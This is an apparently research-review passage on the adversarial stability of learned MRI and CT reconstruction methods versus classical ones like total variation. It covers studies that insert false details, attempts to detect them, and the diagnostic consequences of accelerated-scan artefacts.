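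A rough calculation shows that a perturbation budget of 1 per cent is enough to add a false vessel to the data. A knee image of 320 by 320 pixels with a typical brightness of 0.3 has a length, as a vector, of 0.3 × 320 = 96, and 1 per cent of that is 0.96. A vessel of 50 pixels that is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings has length 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71. Most of the image's length lies in the centre of k-space, which the scan keeps, so the budget covers the vessel's entire measured signal. Any method that fits the data closely will then tend to show the vessel.

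On the real knees, the largest perturbations made tiny vessel-like structures appear in the fat around the joint. Genzel and colleagues describe this as amplification of existing patterns, as with the ellipses, and note that the central region, which matters most to a doctor, was largely unaffected. They also stress that TV's images were already badly distorted at this level, with fine detail blurred in a way they compare to an oil painting. The network had a lower total error than TV, but a reader can see that an image is blurred and may mistake a small false vessel for a real one. They did not repeat the transfer test on the knees, so we don't know whether these vessels were in the data or came from the network.

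The choice of k-space lines also mattered. When vertical lines from the original fastMRI challenge replaced radial lines, both TV and a network produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the scan kept 23 per cent of k-space instead of 17. With vertical lines, upright features of the image lie closer to the null space, so a smaller change in the data can create or erase them.

### Perturbations tailored to each method

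Darestani and colleagues compared four methods on 15-coil knee scans taken four times faster than normal: a U-Net, an unrolled network called VarNet, an untrained network fitted to each scan separately, and a classical method. The classical method was ℓ1 minimization rather than TV, and it looks for an image that a few wavelets (small, localized wave patterns) can describe. For 10 images, they searched for a perturbation targeting each method, up to 8 per cent of the length of the k-space data, and then tested every perturbation on all four methods.

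Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations made for it. A perturbation made for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1 minimization, and vice versa. This explains why Antun and colleagues, who had searched only for perturbations of networks, found that the classical methods withstood them.

In the resulting curves, the untrained network appears slightly more robust than the U-Net and ℓ1 minimization, and VarNet slightly less robust. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods on this basis, since a search may find the worst case for one method and miss it for another. That risk is greater here because they searched in two different ways. For the trained networks, they followed the exact derivative. For the untrained network and ℓ1 minimization, they adjusted the image and the perturbation together in a combined problem, then ran the real reconstruction on the result.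 This second method may well underestimate how badly ℓ1 minimization can fail.

They also tested the methods on unfamiliar scans. The first set was 18 knee volumes from Stanford, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. For the second test, they trained or tuned the methods on knees and tried them on 100 brain images, and the reverse. The third set was the 100 hardest of 995 knee images, chosen with a fifth method so as not to favour any of the four. In each case all the methods lost a similar amount of SSIM, and the best method on familiar scans was typically still the best. VarNet, however, was especially sensitive to the Stanford scans until the researchers adjusted the resolution of the data by hand. Methods with similar average losses could also make different kinds of error. On some brain images, the networks trained on knees left aliasing that the untrained network did not.

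A test on 22 knee images with real abnormalities measured the error on small features, using only the marked area of each image. VarNet had the lowest error, followed by the U-Net, the untrained network and ℓ1 minimization, the same order as for overall quality. So the trained networks preserved small findings better than the other two methods. The test did not cover false findings that a network might have added outside the marked areas.

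### Perturbations aimed at injuries, and at diffusion models

Genzel and colleagues found the centre of the knee largely unaffected, but their search targeted the whole image. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, restricted the target to areas where radiologists had marked an abnormality. They limited the noise to 2.5 per cent of each coil's data, and checked that this was similar in size to the thermal noise already in the scans. The restricted search damaged the marked areas much more than a search targeting the whole image did.

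In one example, at eight times the normal scan speed and with 2 per cent noise, the true image showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, but the U-Net's image could be mistaken for an acute injury and a VarNet's for an old tear. In another, a ruptured ligament looked more uniform in the reconstruction, so a reader could miss the rupture. A senior radiologist helped interpret the images. The VarNet was more accurate throughout, but its SSIM fell about as steeply as the U-Net's, even though it uses the measured data at every step. Both networks were smaller than the standard versions because computing power was limited.

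The same study also tested the effect of a patient lying at a slightly different angle, which happens in every hospital. The researchers rotated the image by up to 5 degrees in steps of 0.1, simulated the scan, reconstructed the image and rotated it back. At −4.9 degrees, one mild sprain became fuzzy enough to suggest a tear, while the same rotation barely affected the image from a full scan. Rotations did less harm than noise, but they are a more realistic threat than a precisely tuned noise pattern because a fair range of angles lowered the SSIM substantially. However, the study included no classical method, and rotation could also harm TV because it changes which parts of the anatomy the skipped lines would have recorded.

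In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (MICCAI 2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues trained their models on 13,651 brain scans and tested them on 108 others. They computed perturbations for two ordinary networks, one of them a type of U-Net, and applied them to the input of a diffusion model. A 1 per cent perturbation computed for the U-Net was enough to distort the grey matter in the diffusion model's image. Larger perturbations produced what looked like random noise, which a clinician may find harder to recognise as a failure than the other networks' artefacts.

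Nobody had optimized these perturbations for the diffusion model, so its true worst case is probably more severe. The model also keeps its image consistent with the recorded data, so anything a perturbation adds to the data enters the image. Han and colleagues suggest that TV might be more robust but did not test this.

### Why the results conflict

One-sided searches explain why Antun and colleagues disagree with the later MRI studies. They don't explain the chest CT results, because Gandikota and colleagues also searched for perturbations that target TV. At the 2.5 per cent budget, TV had a lower error than the U-Net under both perturbations. The perturbation made for TV gave errors of 0.12 in TV's image and 0.14 in the U-Net's, and the one made for the U-Net gave 0.09 in TV's image and 0.25 in the U-Net's.

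Whether total variation (TV) was tuned to the size of the perturbation does not explain the studies' different results either. Genzel and colleagues set TV's tolerance to the exact noise level on the small tasks and chose its weight for MRI with the help of the true images, but the networks still did about as well. Gandikota and colleagues used one fixed weight throughout. TV's errors were almost the same as those of filtered back-projection, which suggests that the weight was too low for perturbations of this size. Retuning would probably have widened TV's lead.

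The length of the search also does not explain the difference in results, since the shorter search found greater damage. Gandikota and colleagues used 20 steps in their main comparison, while Genzel and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 for the networks.

The size of the perturbations is a more likely explanation. Gandikota and colleagues capped the change to each reading at a percentage of the range of the data, while Genzel and colleagues, like the other MRI studies, limited the overall length of the perturbation. If a typical CT reading is 40 per cent of the range, changing every reading by 1 per cent of the range amounts to 2.5 per cent of the length of the data, more than the 2 per cent at which Genzel and colleagues saw false ellipses in CT. Which method is more accurate can depend on the size of the perturbation. If the added error in the chest CT tests stays proportional to the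 cap below 1 per cent, the U-Net would remain more accurate than TV up to a cap of about 0.2 per cent, because its error is lower without a perturbation.

The studies also measured different things. Genzel and colleagues and Morshuis and colleagues maximized the distance from a reference image. Gandikota and colleagues and Han and colleagues maximized the change in the output, as Darestani and colleagues did for the trained networks. On the knees, the U-Net's error rose by only 1.7 points, from 8.2 to 9.8 per cent (the difference was calculated before rounding), but its image may have changed much more. If the new error was unrelated to the old one, their squares add, and the image changed by about 5.5 per cent of its length. The same calculation gives 9.9 per cent for TV. Measuring error rather than change therefore makes both methods look more stable than they were, but here the U-Net was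 more stable than TV by either measure.

Genzel and colleagues favour training noise as the explanation, since they found that networks trained on noiseless data could become unstable. They point out that MRI training data is usually made by discarding part of a full scan, which also produces pairs with no noise between them. But the CT networks of Gandikota and colleagues had trained on noisy readings and still did worse than TV, so training noise cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies used different kinds of noise, however. Genzel and colleagues used Gaussian noise and varied its strength between examples to suit the range of levels they planned to test. The CT networks trained on the Poisson noise of a simulated low-dose scan, which comes from counting a limited number of X-ray photons.

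The remaining differences are in the scans, the images and the networks themselves. None of these studies ran both protocols on the same networks, so it is not yet known how much each difference contributes. For post-processing in CT, the chest tests are stronger evidence because they cover 100 realistic images, while the opposing evidence is one picture of ellipses. For MRI, the evidence on balance suggests that a network trained with noise can match a classical method in total error.

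### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly test methods on unfamiliar images instead of searching for adversarial perturbations, and they focus on methods that learn only what images look like instead of on post-processing. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) examined methods that keep the classical combination of a term for fit to the data and a term for the plausibility of the image, but learn the second term from examples. Most of them outperformed hand-made terms such as TV while retaining their stability.

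In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) compared such learned terms with TV and several diffusion-type methods on CT scans of walnuts. They left out post-processing and unrolled networks, which need training for a particular scanner setting. In one test, they lowered the noise to zero in a scan with 128 angles, where a sound method should approach the true image. TV and the learned terms did so, but DPS, a well-known diffusion method, did not improve.

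Denker and colleagues then retrained every method on the wrong images, such as human organs, ellipses or celebrity faces. Three of the diffusion-type methods did consistently worse than TV. Only a learned term with about 10,000 parameters, compared with 80 million in the large diffusion models, beat TV in PSNR after every kind of training. They suspect that large models reproduce their training images too strictly, but they did not test the effect of size alone.

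*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Its method, which alternates between fitting the data and applying a small denoising network, outperformed carefully tuned TV but did worse than TV when the denoiser had learned from the wrong kind of image. This does not necessarily contradict Darestani and colleagues, who found that the better method usually stays better, because switching from one kind of knee scan to another is a much smaller change than switching to a different class of image. The 2026 paper also does not extend its result to other learned methods.

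### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would search for perturbations of each method separately, using the exact derivative where possible, until extra steps or starting points no longer increase the damage. It would use the same scans for every method and give perturbation sizes both as a share of the data vector's length and as the largest change to a single reading. It would report the error and the change in the image at each perturbation size, starting from zero. It would test TV twice, once with the noise level known and once with a weight fixed in advance, since no hospital knows the size of a worst-case error beforehand. It would also include networks trained with and without noise.

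Stability has to be judged together with accuracy, since a large enough λ makes Tikhonov regularization as stable as one likes. del Aguila Pla and colleagues propose comparing methods after tuning each for its best performance. Comparing them across their full range of settings would be more informative, because it would show whether a network offers a better tradeoff between accuracy and stability or only one that a classical method could match with different settings.

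Average accuracy, worst-case error and the plausibility of the errors are separate questions. Networks have a strong record on average accuracy. Heckel and colleagues note that networks trained end to end, from readings to finished image, took the top places in the 2020 fastMRI and 2024 CMRxRecon challenges. The disputed experiments concern the worst case, and most measure only the size of the error.

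In the walnut scans, with only 16 angles, a diffusion method called DiffPIR reached 27.7 dB, against 23.2 dB for TV. Its images fitted the data to within the noise but contained realistic structures that were not in the walnut. The learned terms blurred the uncertain regions instead, and the better of the two that Denker and colleagues had trained on walnuts reached 29.6 dB.

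## Inserting a chosen false detail, and trying to detect it

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, released in February 2026, Buğday, Saeys and Peck tried to insert a false white line into a small region at the centre of otherwise faithful MRI images without changing anything outside that region.

### A false line in knees and brains

For each scan, the researchers reconstructed the image from the unperturbed data and drew a short white line on it to make the target. The search then minimized the mean squared difference from the target inside a region around the line, plus the mean squared difference from the original reconstruction outside it. Because the two areas are averaged separately, the few pixels around the line count as much as the rest of the image. The search ran for 150 steps and could change the real part of any k-space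 value by at most 10⁻⁶. Morshuis and colleagues had needed full scans as a reference in their search for damage to injured areas, but this search needs only the network's own output.

The team used pretrained networks on knee and brain scans from fastMRI. The paper's title mentions model-based reconstruction, but the fastMRI U-Net is a post-processing network that corrects zero-filled images, so its results apply directly to learned post-processing. The table compares images from clean and perturbed data, first after zero-filling alone and then after the network has corrected them.

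| Network | Scans | Zero-filled images (PSNR / SSIM) | Network outputs (PSNR / SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, single coil | 55.60 dB / 1.00 | 34.24 dB / 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knee, several coils | 50.35 dB / 1.00 | 28.48 dB / 0.82 |
| U-Net | Brain, several coils | 61.72 dB / 1.00 | 26.00 dB / 0.68 |
| VarNet | Knee, several coils | 50.69 dB / 1.00 | 31.70 dB / 0.93 |
| VarNet | Brain, several coils | 60.10 dB / 1.00 | 41.72 dB / 0.98 |

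The budget of 10⁻⁶ is in the units of the fastMRI data, so its size is easier to judge from the change in the zero-filled images. They changed by only 1 to 2 per cent, which is too little to see.

The outputs changed much more, and the U-Net's brain images changed well beyond the line. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a line 40 pixels long and 2 wide that turned from black to white would give a PSNR of about 31 dB on its own. The U-Net's average on brains was 26 dB. The effect also varied widely between scans, with a mean SSIM of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

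Buğday and colleagues also report that the quantity the search minimized almost always ended at 10⁻⁸ or less, which they take as a sign of success. This is weak evidence, because fastMRI pixel values are tiny. If changes of at most 10⁻⁶ per reading alter an image by about 1 per cent, typical pixel values are roughly 10⁻⁴, whose square is 10⁻⁸. A squared error of this size can therefore be large compared with the image.

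The unplanned changes may be more worrying than the line. In brains, they tended to resemble sulci, the grooves between the folds, where there were none. In knees, they often changed the shape of the joint considerably. The researchers judged the brain distortions less severe than those in the knees, although the U-Net scored worst on brains. Scans with several coils seemed more vulnerable than those with one, perhaps because the search can spread a perturbation across the coils.

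The experiment inserted only simple lines. The team suggests copying a real meniscal tear into a healthy knee but did not try it. The search needs full access to the network to calculate derivatives. The team itself judged whether the distortions looked plausible, without a panel of radiologists, and did not test how often random noise has the same effect.

### Changing how a lung nodule looks

Gandikota and colleagues searched for perturbations to CT readings that would change a diagnosis. They used 100 chest images with lung nodules and tried to reverse the label, benign or malignant, that a classifier network gave each reconstructed nodule. An ordinary classifier might change its label without any visible change in the image, so they used one trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They also scaled down changes to rays that missed the nodule, which kept the damage local.

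The search reversed the label in all 100 images for all six reconstruction methods, including TV and filtered back-projection, even at the smallest budget of 1 per cent. The table shows the results at that budget. Errors are shares of the image range, converted from PSNR, and the last two columns show how well each image fitted the unperturbed readings.

| Method | Error near nodule, before | Error near nodule, after | Fit to data, before | Fit to data, after |
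|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 0.027 | 0.077 | 33.81 dB | 33.79 dB |
| TV minimization | 0.026 | 0.073 | 36.52 dB | 36.48 dB |
| Post-processing U-Net | 0.016 | 0.107 | 36.50 dB | 36.46 dB |
| Learned primal-dual | 0.016 | 0.121 | 36.49 dB | 36.28 dB |

TV did better in the tests of overall damage but was still vulnerable here, although the networks' images changed more around the nodule. The perturbations were very small. For the U-Net, they typically changed a reading by about 0.18 per cent of the range, while its clean image differed from the noisy readings by about 1.5 per cent, more than eight times as much.

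Two images that fit the same scan equally well can therefore show nodules that a classifier labels differently. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction problem itself, because the scan data do not fully determine how the nodule looks. However, the classifier's label is only a stand-in for a radiologist's opinion. The search also stopped as soon as the label changed, so some of the nodules may have been borderline to begin with.

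The researchers suggest using such searches to show a doctor several different images that fit the scan and letting the doctor pick the most plausible. This would make the uncertainty visible. But because all the images fit the scan, the doctor would have to choose based on expectations or other information about the patient.

### Checking the image against the readings

The most obvious way to look for a false detail is to check data consistency, but the untargeted CT attacks show that this check can be weak. At the 1 per cent budget, the U-Net's typical image error grew sevenfold, while the mismatch between the data predicted from its image and the clean readings grew by only about 18 per cent (PSNR fell from 36.47 to 35.06 dB).

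A hospital would have only the perturbed readings, and the damaged U-Net image fitted those even better, at 35.71 dB. An undamaged image from filtered back-projection fits its readings less well, at 33.82 dB, so any threshold loose enough to accept ordinary filtered back-projection would also have accepted the typical damaged U-Net image.

The check fails because most of the added error lies in or near the null space, so it changes the data either not at all or by less than the noise.

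A single score for the whole scan can also miss errors that the data do contradict. Suppose a false spot is 10 pixels wide and each angle of a CT scan has 513 readings, so the spot affects about 2 per cent of them. If it doubled the mismatch in those readings, the overall PSNR would fall by only about 0.25 dB. A map of the mismatch would show such a local error more clearly.

The check worked better on some other networks. At the same budget, the mismatch with the perturbed readings was twice the clean level for iRadonMap and 3.5 times for learned primal-dual. But the learned primal-dual images were so damaged that a reader would probably have rejected them even without the check.

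### Comparing the network with TV

A hospital could also reconstruct every scan twice, once with the network and once with a classical method, and look for disagreement. Buğday and colleagues tested this with TV as the classical method. For each scan, they calculated the PSNR, SSIM and normalized error between the network's image and the TV image, first from the clean data and then from the perturbed data. If the scores had formed two separate groups, a simple threshold could have flagged the perturbed scans.

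The two groups overlapped almost completely for every score and both networks, except in the SSIM for the U-Net on brains, which had an unusual peak near 0.1 for some of the scans. The researchers considered even this too unreliable to use. They had not designed the perturbations to avoid detection, and the search did not involve TV.

The overlap probably occurs because a network and TV already differ in texture and sharpness over the whole image, which hides the effect of one small structure. Comparing the images region by region might work better than using whole-image scores, but Buğday and colleagues did not try it. The test also works only if the false structure is absent from the TV image. Buğday and colleagues expected this, but in experiments by Genzel and colleagues, the TV and network images showed the same false ellipses when both methods were given the same perturbed data. Comparing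 the two images would not reveal a false structure that appears in both.

### Maps of the network's uncertainty

A single network can also estimate its own error at every pixel, without a comparison between two methods. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, compared three ways of doing this for a post-processing U-Net that corrected CT images from scans missing 30 degrees of the angular range.

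Their own method, the interval network, replaces the fixed numbers in part of a trained network with ranges, so that each output pixel has a lower and an upper limit. Training penalizes a pixel's range for missing the true value and for being wide, and the width of the range is the uncertainty. The team compared the interval network with two other methods. Dropout switches off random parts of the network in each of 16 runs and measures how much the outputs vary. The other method uses a network with an extra output trained to predict the variance.

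Researchers altered the input images so that the U-Net's output had a false dark square of 50 by 50 pixels. They then measured the correlation between the change in the uncertainty map and the change in the image, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.56 for the interval network, 0.48 for the predicted variance and 0.28 for dropout. When they added the outline of a dove, which was not in the training data, the correlations with the altered area were 0.52, 0.34 and 0.26, respectively.

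The interval network therefore responded in roughly the right place, but detection would be harder in a hospital than these figures suggest. The researchers subtracted the clean scan's uncertainty map from the perturbed scan's, and a hospital would not have the clean scan. The subtraction also removed most of the ordinary uncertainty, such as that along edges. The dark squares were clearly visible and did not imitate anatomy. The researchers added the perturbations after filtered back-projection, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic, and they report no miss or false-alarm rates.

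Oala, Heiß and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* and stressed that one can add the intervals to a network after training. A more recent MRI study, *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, trained networks to predict quantiles, limits that the true pixel value should exceed a set share of the time. In a healthy brain, the resulting uncertainty map followed the real error more closely than one that predicted the size of the error directly. Even so, according to the study, there is currently no way to verify the output of such reconstruction networks or to detect hallucinated structures.

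### When many reconstructions agree

Diffusion models and other random methods can produce many images from one scan. Researchers often use the variance between these images to detect false details, which works only if a false detail appears in some images and not in others. For example, if every training patient with a reading of 8 had the image (3, 5), a model could return (3, 5) every time. The variance would be zero, but the image would be wrong for a patient whose true image is (5, 3).

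*Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction* warns that such collections of images may not cover every possible solution, and that they probably underestimate the uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data. Iagaru and colleagues add that the variance is only meaningful if the model's images stay realistic, which nobody can yet guarantee. If they don't, a hallucination may look like a confident result. Their missing cyst is an example of this false agreement, although it came from repeated noise rather than a random model.

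### Searching for other images that fit the scan

Iagaru and colleagues therefore look for alternatives outside the network. Their automatic method takes a large collection of real images and calculates the scan data each would produce. It keeps the images whose data match the patient's scan to within the noise, then finds the two that differ most. A person can compare these two images to see which details the scan data don't determine. The distance between them estimates the diameter of the feasible set, and that diameter limits the accuracy of every reconstruction method.

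As the collection grows, the largest distance found approaches the true maximum from below, provided the collection samples every kind of realistic image. A small distance therefore doesn't prove safety, because the collection may lack the right images. If no images match, the method produces no estimate, as with the fastMRI brain slices. For satellite pictures, the researchers made matches more likely by cutting the images into small patches. That would be hard in MRI, where every reading depends on the whole image.

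The second method lets a user check whether a particular detail, such as a cyst, is real. It uses the same pasting technique that produced the brain images with altered vessels and a cyst. The user first checks that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the data, then pastes normal tissue over the cyst, leaving out the part of the change that the scanner could measure, and judges the result.

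If the result is a realistic image without the cyst, the scan cannot show whether the cyst is there. If removing the measurable part makes the replacement unrealistic or leaves the cyst in place, the data support the cyst, at least over that alternative. The same steps can test whether the network has missed something.

The method does not need a true image of the patient, but it needs a known linear forward operator. It tests only the details that someone thinks to question. The user judges the result by eye, and the paper does not report how often that judgement is wrong. The method can show that the scan data do not determine whether a detail is real, but it cannot show that the detail is false.

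### Comparing small patches with a full scan

During development, researchers often have a full scan to compare with the network's output, which makes detection easier. Kc and colleagues built a detector for this setting called sFRC. It moves a small window across both images and compares the two patches at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. For each ring of similar spatial frequencies, it calculates the correlation

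FRC = Σ f̂₁f̂₂\* / √(Σ|f̂₁|² · Σ|f̂₂|²)

Here f̂₁ and f̂₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, and the star denotes the complex conjugate. The correlation is close to 1 for coarse features and falls for finer ones, where noise dominates. The detector flags a patch if the correlation drops below a set value at too coarse a scale. The researchers choose the cut-off using known hallucinations, either marked by hand by experts or taken from the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues.

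They tried it on four brain images of children, divided into 196 patches:

| Reconstruction | Patches flagged |
|---|---|
| Full data | 1.0% |
| Zero-filled, half the data | 11.2% |
| Zero-filled, a third of the data | 30.6% |
| U-Net, a third of the data | 21.9% |
| TV, a third of the data | 21.4% |

The U-Net was trained on adult brains, and the detector flagged its reconstructions about as often as those from TV. The researchers and a medical officer reviewed the flagged patches and found errors in the overwhelming majority, such as thickened grey matter where a sulcus had disappeared. The detector missed some errors, including a constriction of the white matter that the null-space map also failed to show. The paper gives no overall miss or false-alarm rate.

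In CT, the team tested the detector on two networks that enlarge low-resolution images fourfold. It flagged 6.5 per cent of the first network's patches on images sharper than those in the network's training set, and 3.7 per cent on images similar to that set. The second network had a higher PSNR and SSIM, but the detector flagged slightly more of its patches, 7.5 and 4.2 per cent respectively. The researchers could not tell whether the second network hallucinated more or only caused more false alarms. The detector missed some false structures in one slice but flagged them in the next, so the method works better on a stack of slices than on a single image.

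The detector measures loss of agreement at medium levels of detail, whether or not the error looks like anatomy, so a flagged patch is not necessarily a hallucination in the usual sense. For example, it flagged between 37 and 39 per cent of patches from bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that enlarges an image smoothly and whose main fault is blur. The result also depends on the cut-off. For a CT method that used only 36 angles, the detector flagged nothing at one setting, but at a stricter setting with smaller patches it found several errors that a medical officer confirmed.

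### Training a detector on artificial hallucinations

To measure how often a detector fails, researchers need images in which they know where the false details are. Human labels are a poor way to locate them. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked hallucinations in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kim and colleagues therefore created hallucinations deliberately. They used a diffusion model to restore 1,450 brain slices from simulated low-quality MRI. For each slice they produced an ordinary restoration, one with false details that contradicted the data, and one with false details that fitted the data. Two experts could not tell the altered images from ordinary ones, and were right only 50.5 per cent of the time.

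The false details that fitted the data confirm how little a consistency check can reveal. In the altered areas, the squared error in the image was nearly twice that of the ordinary restorations (0.041 compared with 0.022). The mismatch with the data was half as large (0.003 compared with 0.006), so the false version would have scored better on a consistency check.

The team then tested how well various scores separate altered images from ordinary ones when the true image is available for comparison. LPIPS, a common score, compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. SHAFE, the team's own score, does the same but gives the most weight to the patches that differ most.

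| Score | Hallucinations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 62% | 28% |
| SSIM | 99% | 0% |
| LPIPS | 26% | 70% |
| SHAFE, general image features | 27% | 25% |
| SHAFE, medical image features | 32% | 14% |

These rates use the best threshold for each score, chosen after the fact, so they are probably optimistic. Even with the rates in the last row, if 1 image in 100 contained a hallucination, a detector would raise about 15 alarms per 100 images, and only about 1 alarm in 21 would be correct.

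Kim and colleagues trained a detection network that takes only the restored image and the measured data as input, so it can be used without a true image. They report its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with a hallucination higher than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.91 for false details inconsistent with the measured data and 0.77 for those consistent with them. On 300 real outputs from three other restoration networks, it was 0.73.

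The gap between 0.91 and 0.77 is unsurprising, since a detail that fits the data can be detected only by its appearance. The detector may have learned to recognise traces of the diffusion model that made the examples, which would help explain its lower score on real outputs. The human labels for the real outputs are also unreliable.

Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a detector. Detectors for adversarial attacks on classifiers have repeatedly failed once the attacker included the detector's output in the search for a perturbation. The team expects the same in MRI and calls for detectors with mathematical guarantees. Their argument is strongest for deliberate attacks, because noise and scanner faults do not adapt to a detector. A trained detector could still be useful against these accidental errors if its false-alarm rate were low enough.

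## What it means for diagnosis

A false structure harms a patient when it changes what the radiologist reports and how doctors respond. A false tear in a joint can lead to needless surgery. A false vessel in the brain can prompt further scans, while a missing one can look like a blockage. Surgeons who treat epilepsy look for small malformations in the folds of the brain, so a false fold could direct them to the wrong place. Radiologists judge a lung nodule partly by its margin, because a ragged edge is more likely to mean cancer than a smooth one.

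Changes too small to see can still affect measurements. Haller and colleagues' review of commercial products, *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (2025), describes a study in which software measured the brain volume of patients with multiple sclerosis on ordinary scans and on faster scans that a network had cleaned up. On the faster scans, the whole brain measured 0.9 per cent smaller on average, and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, 4 per cent larger. People without dementia lose about 1 per cent of brain volume a year, and patients with Alzheimer's disease about 3 per cent. Someone without dementia who had an ordinary scan one year and a faster one the next could therefore seem to have lost almost twice as much as they really had.

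### Why thin, faint findings are most exposed

How clearly a finding shows on a scan depends on its contrast and the number of pixels it covers. Its strength can be measured as its contrast multiplied by the square root of its pixel count. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.05, a round tumour 30 pixels across and 0.2 brighter than its surroundings covers about 707 pixels and has a strength of 0.2 × √707 = 5.3, or 106 times the noise standard deviation. A hairline tear 20 pixels long, one pixel wide and 0.05 brighter than its surroundings has a strength of only 0.22, or 4.5 times the noise standard deviation.

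If a fast scan records 30 per cent of each pattern's strength, these ratios fall to 32 for the tumour and 1.3 for the tear. The tumour is still unmistakable, but if half of all patients had such a tear, even the best possible rule for detecting it would be wrong about a quarter of the time. In practice, the tear is even harder to detect, because fast MRI scans usually keep the centre of k-space, which holds the coarse features, and skip much of the outer part, which holds the fine ones.

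In their review, Haller and colleagues cite a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which readers found 92 per cent of the tumours on the accelerated scans. The readers were more likely to miss tumours smaller than 4 mm that took up little contrast agent. Haller and colleagues note that the study used an unusual protocol, which reduced resolution in a direction where doing so doesn't shorten the scan, so the network may not have caused all the misses.

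The review also shows a patient whose tiny suspected metastases were visible on a conventional scan, absent from a follow-up scan that used a commercial AI tool, and visible again on the next conventional scan. The reviewers ruled out a difference in slice position as the cause. Missing a tiny metastasis may matter little in a patient with several large ones, but it could change the treatment of a patient with no others.

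Large abnormalities are much less likely to disappear. In a series of brain images reprinted in the review, lesions faded as the scan became faster, but they mostly disappeared only when the scan was more than 24 times faster than normal. Commercial products typically make scans two to four times faster.

### Whether chance can produce a worst case

Deliberate attacks are not the main worry. Manufacturers often build the network into the scanner, where users cannot access its input data. An attacker with enough access to a hospital's systems to run an adversarial search could more easily alter the finished image. Post-processing tools that run outside the scanner are easier to reach, but so are their output images.

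Ordinary noise may cause the same false detail as the precisely tailored noise in the adversarial experiments. Haller and colleagues consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that such tailored noise would occur in real life, but any noise with a large enough component along the same pattern can have the same effect.

Suppose a scan has 100,000 readings, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The total noise has a length of about √100,000 × σ, or 316σ. A search for the most harmful perturbation of that length can put all 316σ into a single pattern. Random noise typically puts about 1σ into that pattern, and exceeds 6σ there only about once in a billion scans.

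The search will find a false detail whether its pattern must reach 2σ or 50σ for the detail to appear, so finding one doesn't show how often patients would be affected. Noise alone will cause the detail in about one scan in 44 if the threshold is 2σ, but practically never if it is 50σ.

How often false details appear also depends on the number of harmful patterns. If a network had 10,000 unrelated patterns that each produced a false detail at 4σ, about 27 per cent of scans would contain at least one false detail, although each pattern would appear in only one scan in 32,000. An adversarial search for a single worst case does not count the other patterns.

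Random noise did cause a false detail when Gottschling and colleagues tested Deep MRI on a heart image. The network drew a false dark area with the worst of 100 noise samples, with the worst of 20 new ones and with a single sample. (They added the noise to the image before simulating the scan, which in their simplified scanner amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the readings.)

The best-of-100 result is weak evidence of how often noise causes the dark area. If only 3 per cent of noise samples caused it, at least one of 100 samples would still do so about 95 per cent of the time, and at least one of 20 would do so 46 per cent of the time. The single sample is more informative because nobody selected it, but one sample that produces the dark area rules out only rates below 5 per cent for this image, network and noise level, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Other patients could have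 quite different rates. Counting how many of the 100 samples produced the dark area would give a much better estimate.

Hospital scans also contain errors other than random noise. A faulty receiving coil can distort every scan in a similar way, and patients move or lie at an angle. These errors are structured, so the calculation for independent noise does not apply to them. The small rotations that Morshuis and colleagues tested on knees are one example.

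### New artefacts with a commercial tool

Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens Healthineers product, reconstructs MRI scans from reduced data. In the manufacturer's guide, *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, Zeller explains that the network was trained to remove noise but must also keep its images consistent with the raw data, so it does more than post-processing. It tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy in a conventional image, and Zeller warns that this can mislead radiologists used to conventional images.

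Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated scans made with this tool with standard scans in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. They studied two-dimensional sequences, each of which is a set of slices with a particular kind of contrast. For each anatomical structure, they judged whether the accelerated scan showed its outline better, equally well or worse. Iagaru and colleagues quote the main results:

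| Result for the accelerated scans | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% |
| Quality improved or unchanged from the standard scan | 95.7% |
| Existing artefacts more pronounced | 27.3% |
| New artefacts | 84.8% |

The new artefacts were often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The accelerated scans also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

The high quality scores and the frequent artefacts are compatible. If all the percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 79 per cent had both a new artefact and good or fair quality, so most of the new artefacts were not bad enough to make the image poor overall.

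These figures don't establish that hallucinations in MRI are "not rare events", although Iagaru and colleagues present them as evidence of this. The figures count artefacts of every kind, and a faint band or patch of grain that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy is not a hallucination in the usual sense. The accelerated scans also collected different data from the standard ones, so the faster recording, rather than the network, could have caused some of the artefacts.

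In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes looked like disease on FLAIR images, which make many brain lesions look bright. The accelerated images were less noisy and looked slightly better overall than the standard ones. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional images, showed no lesions. These two cases are better evidence of hallucination than the 84.8 per cent figure, but they do not show how often it happens.

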